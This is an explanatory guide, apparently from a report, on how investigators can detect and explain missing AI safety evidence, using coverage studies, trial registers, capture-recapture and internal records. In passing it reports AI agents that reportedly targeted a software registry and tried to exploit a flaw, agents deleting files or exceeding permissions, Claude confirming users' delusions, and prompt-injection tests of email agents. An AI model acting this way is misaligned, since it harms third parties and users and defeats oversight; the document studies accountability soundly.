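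The value of s depends on whether the law clearly required a report, which can be uncertain, as OpenAI's conduct shows. OpenAI told the AI Office about its most serious known incident. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it did not report another, in which outside researchers said its agents had targeted a software registry and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. Euractiv suggested that the company might be reading "serious incident" narrowly, and that reading may be legally correct. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident it disclosed but may not require reports of future incidents.

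So far the evidence that the EU is punishing candour is weak. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the first information requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, on subjects that included security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Companies that had disclosed nothing could therefore expect questions too. The incidents also harmed third parties, so a regulator would have had grounds to investigate however it learned of them. Under the code, reporting an incident is "not an admission of wrongdoing". But a regulator can still use the facts in the report to prove a violation, and act legal doubts that the principle will hold in practice.

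Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests, while Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the Commission pursues only the incidents that companies reported, other developers will learn to report less and perhaps to monitor less. If it also asks whether developers logged what their agents did and looked for earlier escapes, a developer that kept no records could face a penalty too. The Act does not promise a smaller fine to a company that reports itself, so developers will have to judge from these first cases whether doing so helps.

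## How to find safety evidence that was never produced

An investigator looking for missing evidence has to list what a careful developer would have and then search for each item, because a demand for the developer's documents will rarely reveal a test that nobody thought to run. Each item should be specific, such as a count of how often the developer's agent deleted files without permission. The developer can answer the charge that it lacks this count only by producing it, whereas it could answer the charge that it "never studied the risks" by pointing to any study.

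Comparing this expected-evidence list with the results of the search shows where the coverage gaps are, though not why they exist.

### Writing the expected-evidence list

Five kinds of source can supply the items:

1. Known hazards. Incident databases, lawsuits, users' complaints and research on similar products show what has already gone wrong.
2. The developer's promises. Safety frameworks, system cards and answers to legislators often state what the company will test or monitor.
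3. Rivals' tests. If a company with a similar product has measured a harm, the measurement is possible.
4. Legal duties. Signatories to the EU's code of practice must analyse four named risks, for example, and operators of companion chatbots in California will have to count referrals to crisis services.
5. Product data. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, companies collect everything from prompts and error traces to measures of how each user engages with the product. A developer that stores every action its agent takes could count the actions that users reversed.

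A developer's promise or legal duty to produce a piece of safety evidence is a strong reason to expect it. A single rival having run the test is a weaker reason, because the rival may have different customers.

The evidence an investigator can reasonably expect also depends on what the company does. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image model that a hospital uses to diagnose skin cancer and a retailer uses to check returned goods. The hospital needs to know whether the model is less accurate on darker skin, and the retailer needs to know whether fraudsters can fool it. The developer, which trained the model, has other questions to answer. Saeri and colleagues based their expectations on 272 experts' ratings of how severe 24 types of AI risk were, how vulnerable each industry was to them and who should deal with them.

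An expert panel is a good starting point, but it can miss dangers that only the people affected have noticed, just as Louisiana's air standards missed the short peaks in pollution that worried residents near the refineries. Users' complaints therefore belong on the list even if no expert has ranked the harm they describe.

Each item should name the harm, the product version, the users and the period, and say whether the evidence would be a test, a log, an analysis of the log or a retained record, because data can be missing at any of these stages. For example, "research on children" is too vague to search for, but "the share of conversations with users under 18 in which the June version gave dieting advice" is specific enough for a yes or no answer on whether it exists.

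The investigator should finish the list before searching, because someone who writes it afterwards will tend to list whatever turned out to be missing. Each item also needs a date from which it was reasonable to expect it, since a developer cannot have tested in 2024 for a harm that nobody described until 2026.

### Marking each item

The investigator then searches for each item and marks it as published, known to exist, or not found. The table shows part of a list for a fictional company whose AI agent reads customers' email and acts on it.

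| Expected item | Reason to expect it | Status | What the search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of whether instructions hidden in an email can take over the agent | Known hazard | Published | Method and results in the system card |
| The same test on the version now in use | The company promised to retest after updates | Known to exist | A blog post mentions a retest but gives no results |
| Error rates in languages other than English | Two rivals publish them | Not found | Nothing in the system card, papers or help pages |
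| Record of every action the agent takes | Legal duty to track incidents | Known to exist | The privacy policy says the company keeps it for 30 days |
| Count of actions that users reversed | Product data | Not found | No public figure, and the company did not reply |

The last two rows should be read together because the company has the data needed for the count but deletes it after a month. A regulator who wants the count should therefore immediately ask the company to preserve the records.

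An item is known to exist only if there is specific evidence of it, such as a spokesperson's statement, a citation in another document, a witness or an entry in a privilege log. Whether an item is found depends on the search as much as on the developer. The investigator should therefore record the places searched, the search terms and the date, so that others can repeat the search.

A vague mention should not count as published evidence. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored reports from 0 to 3. A report got 0 if it contained no evaluation, 1 if it said something like "we check for bias" without details, 2 if it gave results but too little about the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail to understand the evaluation. Two people scored 390 of the items separately and then discussed their disagreements, which is a sensible precaution for any list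 that may be used in court.

The investigator should then send the marked list to the developer. If the developer says it never did a study, that is much stronger evidence than a failed search. Silence is weak evidence, because most companies do not answer such letters. When Saeri and colleagues emailed 178 companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, five emails did not arrive and only 16 companies responded.

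### What large coverage studies have found

Researchers have applied versions of this procedure to many companies at once. They can compare only what companies publish, so their results show where to look more closely.

One approach is to count research papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* covers five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities from January 2020 to March 2025. With a language model's help, its researchers picked out 1,178 safety and reliability papers from 9,439 on generative AI and sorted them into eight subjects. The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on making models behave as intended and on testing them, two subjects that mostly concern the stage before release.

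The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for risks that arise when people use AI, such as misinformation, persuasion, and errors in medicine or finance. Only 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers addressed any of these risks. Six company papers concerned effects on people's behaviour, and none covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

The universities did only slightly better, at 6 percent, but they had the excuse that they could not see users' conversations. The search probably missed some relevant papers, because its terms for effects on behaviour included "addictive" and "persuasive" but not "addiction", "self-harm" or "mental health". The count also left out system cards, so it covers the companies' research papers but not all of their testing.

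Reuel and colleagues took 186 reports that developers published with their models and scored them on seven social impacts, including bias, privacy, environmental harm and the working conditions of people who label data. They did the same for 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The developers' reports averaged 0.77 out of 3, and the outsiders' work averaged 2.64.

Part of that difference probably comes from the study's design. Outsiders' studies were included because they were about one of the seven subjects, whereas developers' reports counted even when they didn't cover the subject. Comparisons between developers, and between one developer's reports over time, are more informative. On environmental impact, Meta's reports averaged 2.75, OpenAI's 0.29 and Anthropic's 0, so a developer would struggle to argue that nobody can report it. Meta also published detailed results on bias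 for its early models, OPT and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample.

These scores cannot show whether the companies stopped measuring or only stopped publishing. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from developers, whose answers suggest that both happen. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us", which describes studies that never take place. Another said that companies do not want to look bad on the environment, "so they just don't report anything", which could mean that they have the figures but don't publish them. The interviews were anonymous, so neither remark is evidence about a particular company.

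The broadest of these audits, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to whether a company discloses incidents of misuse. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies usually published some evaluations of their models' risks but said little about how people used the models. They also shared little or no information about the models' societal impact, according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Stanford HAI's summary of the index. The gap therefore appears in company documents of all kinds, not just in research papers.

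*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) starts from harms that have already happened. It compares 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases with the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These reports must describe the risks that matter to investors. Language models sorted both the incidents and the reports' passages on AI risk into the same 24 types, and people checked samples of the work. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident.

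In half of those 1,901 cases, the company did not disclose the type of risk before the incident or in its next report. The filings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as damage to news media. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

The size of the gap depends on how strictly one matches a risk to an incident. The undisclosed share is 50 percent with 24 types, 42 percent with seven broad categories, and 26 percent if a warning about any AI harm counts. An investigator should compare stricter and looser matching in this way before quoting a percentage.

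The filings are even weaker evidence than research papers of whether a company has studied a harm, because a company may study a risk and decide not to tell investors, or warn of a risk it hasn't tested for. Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93 percent of its incidents, but that figure doesn't show how thoroughly it had tested its cars. The comparison also leaves out privately held companies such as OpenAI, which Allmendinger and colleagues link to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

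### Checking a register against what appeared

Medicine has a more reliable way to find unpublished results. A US company seeking approval for a new drug must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its trials, so the agency's files are a nearly complete list to compare with the journals.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's records on 12 antidepressants with what journals had published. The FDA had 74 trials on file and considered 38 of them positive. Journals published 37 of those 38. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 3 were published as not positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94 percent) looked positive, while the FDA considered 38 of all 74 (51 percent)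 positive. The comparison could not show whether the companies and researchers had withheld the results or journals had rejected them.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise for four newer antidepressants. The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11 to 47 percent, though the newer group contained only 15 negative trials. By then, trials had to be registered and a US law required companies to report results, which may explain much of the improvement. The team also searched more carefully than most people who look for missing AI research. When they could not find a trial in print, they checked recent review articles, including one whose writers had asked the manufacturer and another by the manufacturer's staff.

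Even the FDA's files have gaps. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* points out that they omit trials run after a drug's approval. The files released for that study also lacked key results for nine unsuccessful trials, though the results for four of them were found on a manufacturer's website.

AI developers have no comparable public register of planned tests. An investigator can build a rough substitute from safety frameworks, ethics review applications, contracts with outside testers and announcements of research programmes. If one of these mentions a study and no results follow, the investigator can ask what happened to that study. But a register does not include studies that nobody planned, so it can only supplement the expected-evidence list.

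Statistical tests for publication bias cannot reveal a study that was never done. The usual method, the funnel plot, plots each study's size against the effect it found. Results from small studies vary widely by chance, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with unwelcome results have stayed unpublished, one side will look thin. The method can miss even finished studies that went unpublished. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* shows funnel plots for 12 older antidepressants, and none looked lopsided, even though 23 of the 74 trials had unpublished results.

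A study that never began has no result, so its absence doesn't change the pattern of other studies' results. Suppose a developer runs ten honest studies of whether its model helps people make poisons and none of how it affects teenagers. A plot of the ten results would look symmetrical and give no sign that the effects on teenagers were never studied.

### Estimating incidents that nobody recorded

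Incident databases contain only what someone noticed and reported. Capture-recapture, a method also used to count fish, takes two lists of incidents and estimates how many more are on neither.

Suppose one list contains 120 incidents, another contains 80, and 16 appear on both. Together the lists contain 120 + 80 − 16, or 184, different incidents. Of the 80 on the second list, 16 are also on the first, which is one in five. If the second list is a fair sample of everything that happened, the first must contain about a fifth of all incidents, so the total is about five times 120. As a formula,

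N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of incidents they share and N is the estimated total. Here N is 120 × 80 / 16, or 600, so about 416 incidents are on neither list.

The estimate is rough because there are so few shared incidents. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a version of the formula for small numbers. Here, that version gives about 576, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 360 to 790.

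The method can work well on good records. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) tried it on deaths at work in Norway. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths over four years and the national mortality register had recorded 141, with 98 on both lists. The formula gives 171 × 141 / 98, or 246. Adding two registers of compensation claims also brought the number of recorded deaths to 246. The exact match was partly luck, since pairing the inspectorate with one of the compensation registers gave 265, and some deaths may be missing from all four sources. But either estimate was much better than the inspectorate's count of 171.

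Norway also gave its residents identity numbers, which made it easy to tell whether two records described the same death. AI incidents have no such numbers and fit the method's assumptions less well.

The main difficulty is that the lists are not independent. Most public databases of AI incidents rely on press reports, so an incident reported in a national newspaper is likely to appear in several databases, while one that no journalist covered may appear in none. Suppose there really were 600 incidents and the press covered 100 of them. The first database records 70 of those 100 and 50 of the other 500. The second records 50 of the 100 and 30 of the other 500. The lists still contain 120 and 80 incidents, but on average they now share about 38, of which 35 were covered by the press and 3 were not. The formula gives 120 × 80 / 38, or about 253, less than half the true number.

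Shared press coverage therefore lowers the estimate, so if two press-based lists share 16 incidents, an estimate of 600 is more likely to be too low than too high.

Poor matching has the opposite effect. If the investigator overlooks four of the 16 shared incidents because the databases describe them differently, the overlap falls to 12 and the estimate rises to 800. Such matches are easy to miss. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the AI Incident Database, which then had 1,460 incidents, with a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which had 9,218. The two define an incident slightly differently. The monitor also includes stories that combine several events, while the database sometimes puts closely related events under one title.

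A third list helps because two lists alone cannot show whether they depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three. The lists should also get their information in different ways, as the Norwegian registers did with employers, death certificates and compensation claims. For AI, an investigator might combine a press-based database with complaints to a regulator and claims to insurers.

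Even a good estimate covers only harms that someone could have recognised. If a person's health declines over months of talking to a chatbot and nobody connects the two, the case has almost no chance of reaching any list. The figure of 416 also does not mean that developers hid that many incidents, since they may not have known about them.

A regulator with access to a developer's files can compare users' complaints with the safety team's own records. If these are two separate lists, the overlap between them gives a rough idea of how many failures the developer never recorded.

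### Internal documents and staff

Records of how staff organise their work reveal more about a single company than statistics can. Courts and regulators can demand these records, auditors may be able to negotiate access, and journalists and researchers usually depend on leaks, court files or what the company has published.

The list of fields in a database is a good place to start because it shows what kinds of information the database stores, such as the time of a conversation, the version of the model and the user's rating. It contains no conversations, so a company can hand it over without exposing its users. If a chatbot's database has a field for whether the user renewed a subscription but none for whether a safety filter intervened, nobody can count the interventions from that database. The information may be in another system, so the investigator should ask for the field lists of all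 the company's systems. Older versions of the lists are also worth requesting because they show when staff added or removed a field.

Outsiders can sometimes reasonably guess which fields a developer's monitoring logs contain. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* reports that several monitoring products for AI systems, including LangSmith and Langfuse, record activity in similar formats. Public documentation for such a product can show what a developer could record with it, but not which features the developer has switched on.

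Dashboards, the pages of charts that staff use to follow a product, show which numbers people look at regularly. A firm may store data on a harm for years without putting it on a dashboard. That suggests nobody was watching for the harm, though an analyst may still have studied it once and written a report.

Job descriptions, staff charts and budgets show what work a company planned. An advertisement for someone to measure how often an agent exceeds its permissions suggests that a manager considered the question important and that the company did not yet have enough people working on it. It does not prove that anyone did the work, so the investigator should find out whether the company filled the post, what the new employee produced, and whether the company kept the post after its next reorganisation.

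Proposals are more direct evidence, because they show that someone thought of a study and describe what it would have involved. An investigator should ask for every proposal on a subject, including the rejected ones, since a count of approved studies, like the one Meta has given, leaves those out.

Witnesses can explain what these documents leave out. In a US federal lawsuit, one side can list topics and require a company to provide a witness who has prepared to answer on its behalf. This matters for missing evidence because an individual employee can honestly say "I don't know" about a study that another team may have done. The company's witness has to find out what the company knows. A useful order of questions is

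1. whether the company has the count, test or study;
2. where it would be and who would know about it;
3. whether anyone ever proposed it, and what happened to the proposal;
4. what data the company would need to produce it now, and how long that would take.

The last question tests any claim that the work was impractical, such as OpenAI's argument in the copyright case that searching its logs would be burdensome.

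Current and former staff can also describe ideas that never reached a written proposal. But each person saw only part of the company, and some have a grievance or a reason to protect a former employer. "I never saw such a study" is weaker evidence than "I asked for one in March and my manager said no", because the second gives the investigator a date and a person to check. Agreement between people from different teams is stronger evidence than agreement within one team, whose members may have heard the same story.

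### Common errors

The most serious error is to treat unpublished work as undone. In 2024 the Foundation Model Transparency Index began asking companies to submit reports instead of relying on information they had already published. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. A web search a few months earlier would have missed many of those items, although the companies had the answers or could easily produce them.

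Developers can also stop publishing information they once disclosed. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of training its model in 2024, but not in 2025. The company plainly knew how to produce these figures, so the missing ones may well exist. An investigator would need to ask the company whether it has them before accusing it of not collecting them.

Companies can have good reasons for not publishing. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) mentions keeping safety techniques from people who would try to defeat them, keeping useful results from competitors, and not wanting to write a paper.

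An investigator who assumes that a large company must have studied an obvious danger and is hiding the results may spend years demanding a report that does not exist. In the meantime, the company may delete, on its normal schedule, the logs that the investigator could have used to answer the question.

Several other mistakes are common:

- Blaming the developer for a faulty search. Delaney and colleagues had to correct their first version because errors in their code had left out relevant papers.
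- Reading too much into an empty category. The corrected version still found no papers on the safety of several AI systems interacting, or on controlling AI systems that their developers do not trust. But it put each of its 80 papers in a single category, so a paper that dealt with either subject in passing counted elsewhere.
- Mistaking a new measure for a change in behaviour. The index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but many of the indicators and some of the companies had changed. A company that stops disclosing a particular figure, as AI21 Labs did, is clearer evidence of decline.
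- Treating incident counts as rates. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its counts depend on who publishes, so companies with good disclosure programmes appear more often. A developer with no recorded incidents may just be one that tells nobody.
- Counting tests instead of the hazards they cover. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents, sounds thorough. Yet all of its cases involve attackers hiding instructions in material that the agent reads, and they fall under only three of the registry's twelve headings for where incidents arise. A developer could run all 1,054 and still have no evidence about the other nine.

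## How to tell why a gap exists

The expected-evidence list for the fictional email agent includes a count of the actions that users reversed, but nobody could find one. The company may have skipped the count to avoid learning how often its agent makes mistakes. It may also have thought the work too expensive, or done it and never published it. To choose between such explanations, an investigator has to work out what else would be true if each were correct, and then check.

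### The rival explanations

| Explanation | What an investigator would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The firm also turned down other work at that price | It paid more for a study of why customers leave |
| No valid measure | Failed attempts, or a note on why the measures were poor | A rival or a university has a working measure |
| User privacy | The same limits on commercial use of the data | Staff analyse the same logs to increase sales |
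| Fear of spreading dangerous knowledge | A finished study that government testers have seen | The results would be no use to an attacker |
| Haste | Other checks missing from the same release | The gap lasts through several releases |
| Failure of foresight | Nobody inside or outside the firm had raised the question | An earlier warning from staff or users |
| Done but unpublished | A dashboard, a job title or a citation | A company witness testifies that no study exists |
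| Deliberate avoidance | Someone proposed the study, and someone stopped it because of what it might show | The firm published equally bad results on the same subject |

A gap can have several causes at once. In 2024, OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of its model GPT-4o before launch, according to sources quoted by Fortune (2024). Nobody can test everything in nine days, so haste alone would leave gaps. But managers set launch dates, and if staff run out of time for the same kind of test at every release, the managers have in effect decided to do without it.

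Developers can also look for a harm and still miss it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from engineering disasters to AI, lists limited imagination as one reason organisations underestimate risk. It describes developers who worried about bias but did not see that the variable they used as a stand-in for the real quantity hid that bias.

Sometimes a developer has done the work but not yet published it. British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report they expected. Google replied that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including by the UK government's testers, and a longer report appeared in late June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). If Google's account is right, an investigator who marked those tests as undone in May would have been wrong.

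Some gaps fall between accident and intent. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises experiments in which people divide money with someone else. When the effect on the other person is uncertain, participants use the uncertainty as an excuse to choose selfishly while still appearing fair. A manager who keeps postponing a study of harm may also be using uncertainty as an excuse, without having decided against the study.

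A company can also have a gap that nobody chose. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) calls one cause "structural secrecy". Safety teams, product teams and leaders work with different information and incentives, so warnings fail to reach the people who could act on them. An investigator can test this by tracing how far up the company a request for the missing data went. If the safety team asked for the data but nobody who could fund the work saw the request, structural secrecy is the better explanation. If the request reached a manager who repeatedly put it off, avoidance becomes more likely.

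### Evidence that separates them

The most useful early check is whether the firm had the means to do the work. The email company keeps a record of every action for 30 days, so an analyst could probably count the reversed ones within a week, which makes cost a poor excuse. If the company objects that people also reverse actions for reasons unrelated to errors, the analyst could check a sample to see how often that happens.

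Developers can measure some harms without staff reading private messages. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's tool Clio, in which language models rate conversations and summarise groups of similar ones for the researchers. Privacy is therefore a weak reason for not counting these harms at all, though it is a better reason for not tracking individuals over time. Sharma and colleagues say that privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations.

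Another clue is that a firm measures commercial effects and benefits more eagerly than harms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a difference in the statistical standards of Meta's published research. In a study of Facebook's benefits to wellbeing, researchers accepted any result with a p-value below 0.1, where the p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if there were really none. Researchers applied stricter corrections in studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election. In one, people who left the platform cast 2.6 percent fewer votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. Correction raised the p-value to 0.076, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant, although it would have passed the test used for wellbeing. Correction is reasonable when a study tests many outcomes, since some will look significant by chance, so the clue would be stronger if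 one team had used both standards in one study.

The timing of a cancellation can also help explain a gap. Meta cancelled Project Mercury's follow-up work after an unwelcome result and blamed the method. An investigator can test that kind of explanation by checking what the firm did when an equally weak method gave a welcome result. If it usually paid for a better study, the method was probably not the reason for stopping.

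It also matters who stopped the work. A lobbyist who cancels a study is more likely than a statistician to be thinking about its reception rather than its design. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, relays a New York Times report about Chris Lehane, a lobbyist whom OpenAI hired in April 2024. Anonymous sources told the newspaper that Lehane had stopped or sidelined research on AI's environmental impact, on how ChatGPT steers users' career decisions, on long-run economic forecasts, and on differences in ChatGPT use between men and women and between cities and the countryside. If the sources are right, someone with a political job was deciding what researchers studied, which fits avoidance. But the studies of who uses ChatGPT seem less threatening to the company than the others, so a general change of priorities could also explain these decisions.

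If a rival has studied a similar product, a developer has a weaker case for blaming cost for its own lack of a study, because at least one company could afford the work. Once the rival publishes, the developer can also no longer say that nobody had thought of the question. When no company has done a study, they may all have overlooked the harm, or they may all prefer not to know about it.

### Putting a number on the suspicion

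Suppose an investigator believes that, of 100 gaps like this one, 20 are deliberate and 80 are innocent. The odds of avoidance are then 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The investigator now learns that the firm cancelled the study after a bad early result. Suppose that this happens in half of deliberate gaps and a tenth of innocent ones, which makes it five times likelier under avoidance. Among the 100 gaps, 10 deliberate ones and 8 innocent ones will show this sign, so the odds become 10 to 8, or 5 to 4. As a formula,

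new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign under avoidance ÷ chance of the sign otherwise)

which here is 1/4 × 5 = 5/4. Odds of 5 to 4 mean a probability of 5/9, or about 56 percent.

These figures are invented, and nobody has counted how many real gaps are deliberate. The result depends heavily on the starting odds. An investigator who started at 1 to 20 would reach only 5 to 20 from the same sign, a probability of 20 percent. Writing down the starting odds at least lets other people see where they disagree.

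The absence of a sign is also evidence. Of the 100 gaps, 82 would show no cancelled study, 10 of them deliberate and 72 innocent, so finding none would lower the probability of avoidance from 20 to about 12 percent. This holds only if the investigator would have found a cancelled study if there had been one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that where no rule requires documentation, developers have a perverse incentive to suppress records of dangers. If a firm has few records, the lack of incriminating ones is therefore only weak evidence that a gap is innocent.

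The easiest mistake is to treat related signs as independent and multiply their weights. Suppose the investigator also learns that a lawyer ordered the cancellation, and that a lawyer's involvement, considered alone, is also five times more likely under avoidance. Multiplying the odds by five again would give 25 to 4, or 86 percent. But lawyers at this kind of firm may review every sensitive study, and would then be involved in most cancellations, whatever the reason. If lawyers were involved in 9 of the 10 deliberate cancellations and 6 of the 8 innocent ones, the odds are 9 to 6, so the second discovery raises the probability only from 56 to 60 percent.

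For each new sign, the investigator should ask how much more likely it would be if the developer had avoided collecting the data than if the gap had another cause, given everything already known. Three news stories that rely on the same anonymous source count as one sign. An old proposal found in another department's files adds much more evidence, because it could have turned up even if there had been no cancellation.

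### Bad news that developers publish about themselves

Developers sometimes publish findings that reflect badly on their own products, which is the strongest evidence against a general charge that they avoid learning about problems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two examples in January 2026.

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for any that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076 percent, or about one in 1,300, for example because Claude confirmed a user's delusions of persecution. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily.

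Two other results were more awkward for the company. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so training a model to please users could encourage the problem. These conversations also seemed to become more common during 2025, particularly after May, when Anthropic released new models. Sharma and colleagues did not attribute the increase to the models, because it appeared in feedback that users chose to submit, and the kind of people who submit feedback may have changed.

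The study mostly measured the potential for harm. Only 0.048 percent of conversations contained signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs, and that figure is probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so.

The other example is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial in which 52 software engineers, most of them junior, were asked to complete a task with a programming library they had never used. Anthropic reports that engineers with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz straight afterwards, while those without one averaged 67 percent. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it is unlikely to have wanted these results.

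The trial was small and did not test what people remembered later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes another trial, by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised 211 people's scores on a later test without AI, and most of the gain remained after a week. So Anthropic published a worse result for AI than at least one other team obtained.

A company that systematically avoided bad news would be unlikely to run or release studies like these. The studies make it less likely that Anthropic is avoiding bad news on these subjects, and perhaps on related ones, but they are not evidence about other companies. OpenAI's report on its escaped agents is a weaker example, because the organisations whose systems the agents entered might have exposed the facts anyway.

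### Why a firm may study one risk and neglect another

Critics can answer that a firm may be candid about one harm and avoid the subject of another. Studies do show that developers publish much more on how models behave before release than on what happens to users afterwards.

Commercial usefulness explains part of this. When Delaney and colleagues sorted safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 39 percent concerned better ways of training models on human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful to customers. Only 1 percent concerned building simple demonstrations of deception and other worrying behaviour to test safety techniques on. Under this explanation, a risk can go unstudied because research on it doesn't improve the product, even if nobody fears what the research would find.

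AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, makes a more serious charge. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that cigarette makers called for more research, whereas AI executives draw attention away from present harm by warning that their products could end civilisation. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them paused. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the warning about extinction, and she later praised voluntary rules designed by the companies.

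Müller and Spielkamp argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that companies have a motive to favor research on distant catastrophes. Such research costs a company nothing in the near term, they say, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. The company can also look responsible while avoiding accountability for more immediate harms. They add that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to the outsized attention those risks get.

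The motive is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. An executive who sincerely feared both a catastrophe and losing to rivals would also have broken the pause. Kayser-Bril thinks companies more likely noticed how well the story worked than planned it together. Talk of severe risk has also brought developers burdens, such as the EU's testing duties. But the EU's code of practice leaves harm to public mental health to developers' judgement, roughly as AlgorithmWatch would have predicted.

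*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best-known test of the distraction claim. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK, some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, or read no headlines. Those who read about catastrophe generally became more worried about it, but did not consistently become less concerned about bias, misinformation or job losses. In one experiment, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction. A larger follow-up found no such drop.

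This is good evidence about ordinary readers, but AlgorithmWatch's complaint is mainly about lawmakers and money. An investigator testing that complaint inside a company would need several years of budgets and staff numbers for each kind of risk, and would look for people moving from work on present harms to work on distant ones.

The two kinds of research can also support each other. Müller and Spielkamp include threats to users' autonomy among the topics that long-term research may crowd out. Sharma and colleagues measured such threats and linked them to the fear that people could gradually lose influence over society as AI takes over more of its work.

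### Safety research that stays inside the company

Some apparent gaps are finished studies that outsiders never see. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based on public statements and conversations with current and former staff, found signs of this at all three leading developers. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research on existential risk was published. Both may be right, because French-Owen was describing safety work that dealt mainly with practical problems such as abuse and self-harm. If so, the unpublished research was mostly about present harms.

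Former employees also describe pressure. Steven Adler met resistance at OpenAI to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk, and the essay cites an unnamed policy researcher who said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on publishing such work. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a WIRED report in which four anonymous sources say the company had become more guarded about research on AI's possible harm to the economy. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the economic team's scope.

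Self-protection alone does not explain Google DeepMind's restrictions on publishing research. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a Financial Times report that the company delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said it held back work that made Google's models look weak, but also work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. If the company cared only about its image, it would have published the findings about OpenAI.

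According to the essay, most safety work that goes unpublished probably does so for ordinary reasons. For example, many improvements are too small to write up, and published accounts of AI misbehaviour could end up in training data and teach later models to misbehave. The essay also suggests self-interested reasons. A company might keep a safety method to itself as a selling point, or stay quiet about one that works but is too expensive to use, because critics would ask why it wasn't using it.

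A company that requires approval for publication will usually have a record of the papers it refused or delayed. An investigator who obtains that record can find finished studies and see who objected to them.

### When the motive matters

The reason a study is missing makes no difference to someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot with a private crisis. Unpublished work can create new gaps, because outside researchers may not study an obvious question if they assume the developers have already answered it. A regulator could waste years trying to prove a motive, and does not need to prove one if it can order a test.

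Users are at greater risk if nobody did a safety study than if the company did one and kept it private, because engineers who have the results can still repair the product.

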